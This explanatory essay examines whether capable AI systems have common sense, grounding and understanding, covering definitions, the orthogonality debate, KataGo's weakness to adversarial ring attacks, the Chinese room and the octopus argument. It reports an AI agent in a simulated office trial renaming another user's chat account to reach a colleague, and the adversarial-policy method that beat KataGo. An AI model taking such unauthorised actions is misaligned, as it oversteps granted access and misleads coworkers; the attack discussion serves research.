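# AI capability and human-like understanding, common sense and grounding

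## What is being asked, and what do the words mean?

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that adults share and use without being told to. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to give it to machines since the 1950s, with little success for most of that time. The subject now mainly concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and that companies often train further to follow instructions and take actions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. These systems do skilled work in many fields, but researchers still disagree about whether they understand the world in anything like the way people do.

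The clearest recent example of skill comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that many mathematicians had ranked as the most important open problem in the field. Alpöge had help from Anthropic's model Claude, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and the proof had passed several independently written checking programs.

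Language models have also failed questions that a child can answer. In a 2023 test recounted in Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Tomer Ullman described a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Someone who sees only the label will expect chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 missed the difference in many such examples. Around the end of 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reported several such errors in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*. In one, an OpenAI model put the Earth in view of an astronaut on the far side of the moon. Those models are long out of date, and their errors are weak evidence about current ones. But in 2026 some leading models still made this kind of mistake, advising people to walk to a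 nearby car wash to get their car washed. Such models have an uneven capability profile, or "jaggedness", meaning that they are very strong at some tasks but weak at others that people find no harder.

### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. It is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers, which change them using information from earlier in the text. The list for "bat" may at first represent both the animal and the sports equipment, then only the equipment if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

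Training compares this forecast with the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model. Whatever its weights encode about gravity or birthday parties is there because it helped to predict text, not because anyone entered facts about them.

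A base model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it an awkward assistant. Developers fix this with further training, called post-training. They train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and they use human ratings of its outputs to train it to produce more of what raters prefer. Some models, called reasoning models, go through another stage that trains them to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

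Most users interact with a model through a harness, the software that supplies its memory, tools and context. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a trained system on its own from an "embedded" system, which can also use tools or the internet, and a "distributed" system, which includes several models or a human partner. Whether we conclude that a system understands can depend on which of these we are judging. A mathematician, Claude and a proof checker all contributed to the Riemann proof, so it is more directly evidence about that combination than about Claude alone.

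### Capability, common sense and grounding

Capability means how well a system performs tasks, regardless of how it does them. Two programs that solve the same problems equally well are equally capable on those problems, even if one searches blindly through a billion options and the other uses an elegant shortcut.

Common sense became a goal of AI research with the computer scientist John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). McCarthy noted that programs were beginning to solve problems that require high intelligence in people, yet nobody had programmed some kinds of verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do, which is much the same contrast that starts today's debate. He proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve by stating facts to it. It would count as having common sense if it deduced by itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences of anything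 it is told", using what it already knew as well. For example, if told that it is raining and that the window is open, it should work out that the sill is getting wet.

Half a century later the problem was still open. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrated it with questions that sound silly. Could you make a salad from a polyester shirt? When someone pushes a pin into a carrot, does the carrot or the pin end up with a hole? They gave several reasons why such knowledge is hard to program. One is that everyday conclusions are usually plausible rather than certain, so strict logic fits them badly. Another is that rare cases vastly outnumber common ones. The phrase "of the year" appears constantly in English text and "moldy blueberry soda" hardly ever, but any adult who comes across the soda knows not to drink it.

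The boundary of "common sense" is unclear. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) compares researchers' definitions, including one by Davis that separates common sense from encyclopedic and expert knowledge. The fact that the sun is very bright counts as common sense. So does the fact that nobody can walk from Central Park to the Golden Gate Bridge in fifteen minutes, even though it involves two named places. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) emphasizes use, defining common sense as the ability to make "effective use" of everyday knowledge in reaching ordinary goals. This emphasis seems right. A robot may be able to state that water spills from a tipped glass, but it lacks common sense if it then plans a movement that tips the glass.

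Grounding is the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world it is about. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The number itself doesn't refer to any object. The label is connected to strawberries because the training pictures labeled 949 showed strawberries and the people who sorted them had strawberries in mind. If a model is trained only on text, any such connection depends on the people who wrote the text, and whether that is enough is one form of the symbol grounding problem.

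### Three senses of "understanding"

Researchers do not agree on what it would mean for a machine to understand something. In Harvard University's *Does AI understand?*, the data scientist Keyon Vafa says there is "definitely no consensus". Much of the argument about AI comes from people using "understand" in different senses, which a thought experiment by Chen and colleagues distinguishes.

Suppose two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and reads off the answer. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affects the measurements. Which program understands falling objects better?

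On the ability-based view, understanding is the reliable use of knowledge, so the programs are judged by what they can do. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held a related view. He identified the meaning of a word with its use, which suggests that a person understands "bottle" if he or she can use the word properly in different situations. LOOK-UP scores higher on the test, but reliable use has to cover new cases too. If the programs are asked for the distance after 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP returns nothing because its table has entries only for whole seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. So even the ability-based view can favour EQUATION if the test goes beyond the stored examples.

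A second camp holds the model-based view, that understanding consists in having the right internal structure. EQUATION has an explicit relation between time and distance, which implies that doubling the time quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP lacks this relation, however well it scores. A world model is an internal structure that mirrors how some part of the world works and that a system can use to predict it. Researchers look for world models in neural networks using probes, which are methods for finding out what information or structure a network has learned.

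Both views have a weakness, so in practice researchers need evidence of both internal structure and ability. An internal structure can go unused. Few people would say that someone who constantly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if a brain scan showed the law encoded in the person's neurons. Tests of ability are always finite, so inferring a general ability from a set of right answers can go wrong.

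The remaining sense is conscious grasp, the experience of seeing how something fits together. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The mother is talking about an experience, which a dictionary cannot supply. They treat experience as a requirement that one may add to either of the other views, and they note that there is no widely accepted way to measure it. The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide in people, who often feel that they understand things they do not. For these reasons, the question of conscious grasp is best set aside. Researchers can count a system's right answers on new problems, and look for structure in its network, without settling whether it experiences anything. This does leave something out, because understanding another person's grief may well require knowing what grief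 feels like, and a test of everyday reasoning cannot show whether a machine knows that.

Whether people understand a machine's work is yet another question. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof ought to give people insight, and that the recent AI proofs have not. The complaint has some force when a proof is 17 million lines long. But it concerns what readers gain from the proof, and leaves open how much the system that produced it understood.

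### Performance and competence

A student who memorises ten years of past papers may score 90% on an exam that repeats the old questions and 40% on one with new questions. The 90% is the student's performance, meaning the observed score. Competence is the general ability that the examiner wanted to measure, and the student has much less of it than the 90% suggests.

Language models are especially likely to have seen test questions before, because they train on much of the public internet, where many tests are available. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a model that has trained on a test to a student who received the questions beforehand. Its experiments suggest that high scores come partly from memory of the questions and of online discussion about them, partly from real generalisation to similar cases, and partly from reliance on surface wording. The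 paper proposes withholding the questions and varying their phrasing.

A test score can also understate competence. A student who knows the material may fill in the wrong column of the answer sheet. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model may be unable to reply in the format a test requires, yet still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of a story. Comparisons with people can add to the unfairness, because human participants often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither. So neither a single failure nor a single pass is enough to establish whether a model has an ability.

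### Four questions in place of one

"Does AI understand the world as we do?" bundles together several things that evidence can settle separately:

1. As systems become more capable, do they give right answers on matters of common sense?
2. Do they give human-like answers, and make human-like errors?
3. Do they have human-like concepts, and reach their answers by human-like processes?
4. Where they differ from people, does the difference matter in use?

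The term "human-like" needs qualifying, because a system can resemble people only in its answers. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) compares people with language models on several tasks, mostly linguistic ones, and finds that the models often do as well or better but process language in strikingly different ways. Greater accuracy can also make a system less human-like, as when it avoids the predictable mistakes people make about probability. Davis and Marcus, who have criticised AI's lack of common sense for years, accepted in 2015 that intelligent machines need not copy human cognition directly.

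Three machines show how the answers can diverge. The "right answers" column covers each machine's own task, as nobody consults a calculator about salads.

| | Right answers? | Human-like answers and errors? | Human-like concepts and processes? | Does the difference matter in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes, within its range | Same answers as a careful person, without the slips | No: circuits operate on binary digits | Hardly ever |
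| Chess program | Yes, beyond any human player | Partly: some of its best moves look strange to experts | No: it examines far more positions than a person could | Not for winning; more for a student who wants to know why |
| Language model | Often, but unevenly | Partly: some errors are familiar and some are bizarre | In dispute | Depends on the task and on who checks the work |

Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects specialised models to help find cures for rare diseases even if they do not know what a disease is, and thinks this would certainly be useful. A researcher would presumably test any such drug before anyone took it. Similarly, a calculator has no common sense, so the person using it supplies what is needed by choosing which numbers to add and noticing that a grocery bill of nine million must be wrong.

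A model that acts through a harness may have nobody in that position. Marcus and Davis describe a 2024 trial in which AI agents did simulated office work. One agent needed to ask a particular colleague a question but could not find that person on the company's chat system, so it changed another user's name to the colleague's.

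## Must a far more capable system have common sense?

The 2024 agent that couldn't find a colleague on the chat system renamed another user, which an office worker would not do. The agent may just have been too weak, in which case better agents will stop making this kind of mistake. Some researchers go further and argue that a system far more capable than people could not lack common sense, because it could never have become so capable without it.

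As a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. A system that outdoes people at practically every task must succeed at tasks that involve objects, people and language.
2. It can do this reliably, in situations nobody prepared it for, only if it has an accurate model of the world, people included.
3. An accurate model of the world and its people contains common sense, such as what spills, what people mean by their words and what they want.
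4. So the system has common sense.

Many who make the argument then take another step:

5. A system with common sense would not pursue its goals in ways that people would obviously hate.

The debate began with step 5. Writers on AI risk had described superintelligent machines that follow an instruction with disastrous results, and critics replied that a machine that intelligent could not make such a foolish mistake.

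### Three versions of the argument

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) responded to an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A superintelligent climate controller is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and concludes that it should reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell objected that intelligence cannot be so neatly separated from other qualities. In people it is closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self, and she expected a machine's goals to develop along with its other qualities as it took part in human society. She thought that general intelligence was impossible without common sense and social judgment, which would keep those goals in check.

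Mitchell also doubted that a generally intelligent machine would keep a computer's speed and precision. She cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered that perhaps it would not, since people's neurons also do complex calculations, but people can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. Mitchell admitted that she could not prove her view, which rests on humans as the single example of general intelligence. Developments since 2019 have weakened it. Her estimate that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries" now looks much too long, and a language model with a calculator in its harness can easily add fast. She nevertheless restated the common-sense argument in *Why AI is harder than we think*, where she also stressed how closely human thought depends on the body.

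In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, so engineers would not have to add it afterwards. Only in a television comedy, he said, would a robot told to "Grab the waiter" lift the head waiter over its head. He criticized scenarios such as an AI flooding a town because its goal was to maintain the water level behind a dam, or putting everybody on a dopamine drip to maximize happiness. He called such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet foolish enough to make elementary mistakes about what people mean.

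Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, tried to turn the complaint into a proof of contradiction. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. The story works only if the machine disregards its programmers when they tell it that the dopamine plan is a perfect example of such an error. Loosemore called the assumption behind this response the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning that once the machine reaches a conclusion, no evidence can make it doubt its reasoning. A machine that knew it was fallible and acted on this doctrine would contradict itself. Loosemore predicted that it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

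### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Rob Bensinger replied to Loosemore in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows but doesn't care*. It follows up an older thought experiment, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until it gets a result that scores well on the user's definition of a good outcome. The device has a regret button, and the definition gives a huge penalty to any future in which the user presses it. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them before they can press it. The device has no idea what a person is, which could explain the failure, but Bensinger's point was that a genie with a perfect understanding of the user could do the same thing. It would know what the user wants, but whether it acts on that knowledge depends on its goals.

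People show the same gap. A successful con artist knows very well what the victim wants.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general claim as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he applied this to an AI that is given the goal of making people happy and pursues it by putting electrodes in their brains. Such an AI may well understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is happiness as its code defines it, and knowing what they meant doesn't change that goal.

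So Bensinger and Bostrom deny step 5, but neither says that a highly capable system would lack the knowledge in step 4. Bensinger expected a superintelligence to understand our wishes better than we do. The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and gives no probability that a particular training method will produce a particular goal.

This answers Loosemore fairly directly. When the programmers protest, the machine learns that it has done something they did not intend. That is a reason to change course if it is trying to do what they intend. If it isn't, it has made no mistake by its own standards, and it can accept without contradiction that its reasoning is fallible in general. A commenter on *The genie knows but doesn't care* illustrated the difference with a program that is supposed to hit a tennis ball but always dodges it. The program may calculate the ball's path perfectly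 and dodge because someone inserted a wrong instruction. Better physics would not fix that, because the program has no false belief about the ball.

Pinker had already accepted the reply's main premise. Earlier in the same article he criticized people who confuse intelligence with motivation, and wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If goals are separate from intelligence, an AI can understand "Grab the waiter" and still do something else. His argument does make it unlikely that a very capable machine would do harm through misunderstanding alone.

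Bensinger argued that programmers must write a machine's goals before it is clever enough to understand them, so they cannot use its later cleverness to explain what they meant. This part of his case fits current language models less well, because the order is roughly reversed. A base model has absorbed a great deal about what people mean by "helpful" before post-training starts to shape what it does. Developers can build on this to train good behaviour more easily, but a model could still understand what people mean without being motivated to act on it.

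### Does capability require a model of the world?

Premise 1 is close to being true by definition. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, so a machine that kept misreading people would not qualify. But a machine could be extraordinarily capable at mathematics or programming, and act in the world through a harness, without being superintelligent in this sense. The argument doesn't apply to such machines, which include today's uneven systems.

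In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to be a counterexample to premise 2, though the premise looks plausible. Suppose programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins with A and types the next sentence in it, B. The judge replies with C, and the machine looks for a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up. Its answers are sensible because the programmers listed only sensible conversations, but the machine just matches strings, and Block said it has the intelligence of a toaster.

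The list would have to be very long. Suppose the judge types 500 words in the hour, with ten sensible choices for each word, which is a low estimate. The judge could then type 10⁵⁰⁰ different things, and the list must include a reply to each. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store one reply, the machine would run out of storage after about 80 of the judge's words.

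Block accepted that a machine that merely looks up its answers could not be built in practice. This does not defeat his argument, which is about what intelligence is. If such a machine could in principle give all the right answers, then intelligence must also depend on how a machine produces them, as the model-based view of understanding holds.

But the objection is strong when applied to real machines. A model with ten trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹³ bytes, far too few to store 10⁵⁰⁰ replies. If it converses sensibly for an hour on whatever the judge brings up, it can't have stored all the conversations. It must have found regularities that let it answer new questions, much as the falling-object formula covers times missing from the table. This supports premise 2, but it doesn't show which regularities the model found or whether a person would recognise them.

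### Why a capable machine might think differently

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman rejected both a single boundary between things with minds and things without them, and a smooth scale from simple minds to complex ones. He proposed surveying the many possible designs to find out what each mechanism makes possible and what a system loses without it. Human minds would take up only part of the space of possible designs. If he is right, a system could be more capable than a person without having a more powerful version of a human mind. But this is only a point about possibility, and a training method might still reliably produce human-like minds.

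The psychologist Thomas Griffiths gave a reason to expect that it won't, in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He traced much of what is distinctive about human thought to three limits:

- People have limited time. They must learn from the experience of one lifetime, so they need strong built-in expectations that let them generalise from a few examples.
- They have limited computation. A brain has to fit in a skull, so people break problems into parts, use rules of thumb and choose carefully what to think about.
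- They have limited communication. Nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, so people rely on language and teaching, and on building up culture over generations.

Machines do not share these limits. Developers can add processors, and they can copy a trained network exactly in minutes. Machines can also get far more practice. Volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games to the open-source Go program KataGo since late 2020, according to its training site. That is over 500 times the roughly 180,000 games a professional would play at ten a day for fifty years. A system with that much practice has little need to learn from a few examples as people do.

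Griffiths's argument is persuasive about process but weaker about concepts, because two systems with different limits still have to deal with the same world. Machines also have limits, including the cost of training and the need to answer quickly, so some of the shortcuts that suit people might suit them too.

### Why its concepts might resemble ours anyway

The best-developed case for shared concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021. Take the air in a bicycle tyre. It contains an enormous number of molecules, but to predict how the bicycle will ride you need only a few figures, such as the pressure. In symbols, let *X* be the full details of the tyre's air and *Y* the things at a distance that it affects. A good summary *f*(*X*) is one for which

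*P*(*Y* | *X*) ≈ *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*)).

In other words, once you know the summary, the remaining details hardly improve your predictions about *Y*. Wentworth's hypothesis combines three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a summary exists that is far smaller than the full details and contains nearly all the information relevant far away.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
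3. A wide variety of minds and learning systems will find and use approximately the same summaries.

The first claim concerns physics, and the tyre makes it easy to believe. Children give some support to the second, as they often learn what "dog" covers from a handful of examples, which would be odd if the world did not already suggest the category. The third does most of the work here. If it holds, a capable machine should end up with concepts such as "tree" and "promise", however it was trained, and people could hope to translate its concepts into theirs. (The Platonic representation hypothesis is a related conjecture that the internal representations of different networks become more alike as the networks improve.)

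The main difficulty is the choice of *Y*. A cook and a chemist summarise the same oil differently because they want to predict different things. Our summaries might be too coarse for a system that could track far more detail than we can, for purposes we do not have. Wentworth presented the idea as a hypothesis to test, which seems appropriate.

Language models have a second route to human concepts because they train on human writing. If a child in a story knocks a full glass off a table, the next sentence may mention a puddle, broken glass or an angry parent, and a model that has encoded what spilling involves will predict that sentence better. People wrote the text for other people, using human concepts, so those concepts are a good way to compress it. On this argument, a model inherits many of the results of Griffiths's limits without having those limits.

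This is the strongest reason to expect everyday knowledge in a capable language model.

### A Go program that missed what amateurs see

KataGo is a useful test of both sides. It plays far better than people, and it learned mainly from games against itself, with no human text to learn concepts from. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves.

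Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacking program is so weak at Go that amateurs beat it.

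The attacker builds a small group of stones. KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the threat only one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

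KataGo's developer, David Wu, began a repair in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but after more training the attacker won 47% of games again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs against newly trained attackers, with the defending program searching 65,536 positions per move:

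| Repair | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions with rings (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A new program with a different network design, the vision transformer | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder to find. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), a mixed network design also cut an attacking program's success rate from about 70% to 24%. But all three winning attacks in the table still used rings, in variations that people find no harder to handle. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, Wu explained that rings are rare in self-play and take a vast number of forms. The network does not apply enough of what it learned from ordinary fights to rings, so training on some rings leaves flaws in how it handles others.

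It is unclear whether the latest networks still have the weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists it among the flaws of such programs, but based on the earlier experiments. KataGo's volunteers released stronger networks in March and April 2026. In July the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). That match provides little evidence about rings, because Shin had a two-stone head start and far more time to think, and won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory.

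KataGo does not refute premises 1 to 4, which concern systems that outperform people at practically everything, but it does show that a system can get superhuman results in a field without grasping its basics. It also casts some doubt on Wentworth's third claim. An amateur's idea of a capturable group covers rings, whose safety can decide the game, but KataGo, a far stronger player that was trained differently, arrived at a summary that doesn't cover them. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that rings came up too rarely in training to matter. That may be right, but then a machine's concepts can be trusted only to the extent that its training was varied. Language models encounter a much wider range of situations in human text, so they should have fewer such gaps, and those gaps are most likely to involve unusual combinations of ordinary things.

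## Does understanding require contact with the world?

Human writing covers far more situations than a Go program's practice games, but a model trained only on text encounters those situations only through words. Developers can train a base model on a million sentences about spilled water without ever exposing it to water. Some philosophers and linguists think that such a model cannot understand the word "water", however well it uses it. Others think that understanding a word mostly consists of using it well. In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* cites, about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language.

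### The man in the room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story, because its programmers had given it a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that it literally understood the story.

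The philosopher John Searle replied with a thought experiment in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand back when he receives certain others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. To the people outside, he is answering questions about stories, and the rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either and that its symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics".

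Many critics answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The argument depends on that last step, from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands", which is doubtful. A laptop can imitate an old games console, and the imitation can play games that the laptop's operating system can't, even though it consists entirely of the laptop's activity. A process that a person carries out by rote might likewise have abilities that the person lacks. Searle found it absurd that a man plus some bits of paper could understand Chinese, but that picture is misleading. A model with a trillion weights that uses all of them needs about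 a trillion multiplications for each token. At one multiplication a second, the man would need some 30,000 years per token, and nobody has reliable intuitions about a process like that.

Searle also assumed that the room's answers are perfect, so the Chinese room gives no reason to expect a machine without understanding to make mistakes. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, but he denied that running a program could ever be enough, even one that simulated every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He said the program is missing whatever he has when he reads English but not when he reads Chinese. This seems close to the conscious grasp that no test can yet measure.

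### The dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself, rather than meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) turns this into a problem about graphs, in which an arrow runs from each word in a definition to the word it defines. If you know "young" and "horse", you can learn "foal" from its definition. But if the dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", you must have learned one of them in some other way. The same goes for every closed loop of definitions, however long. If you delete the words that aren't used to define any others, and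 repeat until there are none left to delete, you get a "grounding kernel". A reader who knows the kernel, or often just part of it, can learn the rest of the dictionary from its definitions.

Harnad's argument requires only that some words get their meaning from outside the system, not that each word has a separate experience behind it. He thought engineers could meet this requirement by combining symbols with a neural network that learns to sort what its sensors pick up, so that the most basic symbols name categories the system can recognise. His target was also narrower than Searle's. He was criticising programs that manipulate explicit symbols, while Searle's argument also covers neural networks (Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*).

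A large collection of text also gives a learner much more than a dictionary does, including instructions, quarrels, eyewitness reports and different people's descriptions of the same event. The later dispute is about whether this extra text can replace the missing experience.

### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

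The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's version turned out. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", a reply that B often gave to similar messages. A may well accept this. Finally, a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus can't give a useful answer.

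The story illustrates a more exact argument. Bender and Koller treated meaning as a relation, *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression, such as "Open the window!", and *i* is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey, such as that the listener should open a particular window. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. Text contains only the expressions, so a learner trained on text alone cannot find out which intentions go with them. They added that more text would not help, because it would also contain only expressions.

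Bender and Koller also described a test in which a model is trained on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without seeing what any program outputs, and is then asked to run one. They admitted that this would be patently unfair, and said that the unfairness was their point.

The argument relies on the claim that text carries too little information about what lies outside it. Bender and Koller, unlike Searle, expected this to show in behaviour, with a system trained only on text failing any sufficiently sensitive test. When they typed A's plea about the bear into GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the example no longer supports the prediction. But this doesn't clearly refute the argument, which Bender and Koller explicitly limited to systems trained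 purely to predict text. Developers now also train models on pictures, on human ratings and on whether code passes its tests.

Bender and Koller accepted that a model could in principle learn the meaning of Java from code on GitHub, because some of that code contains tests that list inputs with their correct outputs. They called this partial grounding, and said that the learner would need a built-in ability to recognise and interpret such tests. The concession may be larger than it looks, because ordinary writing has many similar pairs. For example, a recipe followed by a complaint that the sauce curdled connects an instruction with its result. If a network can learn by itself which passages report results, then text contains much of the grounding it supposedly lacks.

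Bender and Koller also cited research on children. Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German from it, and babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from recordings. Toddlers learned a new word when the speaker was looking at the same object as they were, but not when the voice came from behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about children, but children hear a tiny fraction of the words that developers train a model on, so the studies are limited evidence about what a different kind of learner could get from far more text.

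### Meaning from relations between words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argued for conceptual role theory, the view that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts rather than from a link between words and things. They asked readers to imagine a country whose postage stamps are clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house. We would still call them stamps because people pay for them to have things delivered. The meaning of "stamp" depends on how it relates to "letter", "pay" and "deliver". Similarly, much of what "force" means lies in its relation to mass and acceleration in *F* = *ma*. A model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to have them delivered has learned part of the concept of a stamp.

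There is some evidence that networks learn such relations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that even simple word vectors, the lists of numbers that older and much smaller systems assigned to words, correlate significantly with people's ratings of how concepts are related. It also notes that the theory traditionally requires more than similarity, since a thinker must also draw the right inferences and combine concepts correctly.

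*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the reply even for logical words, where it looks most plausible. "And" doesn't refer to any object, and on many accounts its meaning comes from rules, such as that you may infer *A* from "*A* and *B*". A language model can follow these rules, but the paper holds that its "and" is still meaningless, because words have meaning only when someone uses them with the right kind of intention. The dispute is then about whether a model can have intentions, and the argument doesn't predict which questions a model will get wrong. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) is more moderate. It accepts that inferences matter, but argues that even a theory based on them needs some interaction with the world, such as someone pointing and saying "this is a cat".

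A simple case supports this last view. You can't tell someone on a distant planet, in words alone, which side you call "left". You can say that most people write with the other hand, but that helps only someone who has seen people write. Your words can specify how left relates to right and to hands, but not which side is which. (A physicist could settle it with an experiment on radioactive decay, but an experiment is also contact with the world.) So Piantadosi and Hill go slightly too far when they say that the right relationships let you determine what a word refers to. But one labelled photograph would fix "left" and many related words at once. Relations between words can therefore settle most of what the words refer to, and may need only a little contact with the world to settle the rest.

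### Borrowed reference

Even that small amount of contact may be unnecessary for reference, if speakers can borrow reference from one another. Most people who use the name "Aristotle" have had no contact with him. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two cases. In the first, ants happen to trace the word "Peano" in the sand. In the second, a man called Luke has read one line about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and wrongly believes that Peano discovered the incompleteness proof, which was Kurt Gödel's. Luke's word refers to Peano and the ants' pattern doesn't. Luke's beliefs can't explain the difference, because his main belief about Peano is false. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

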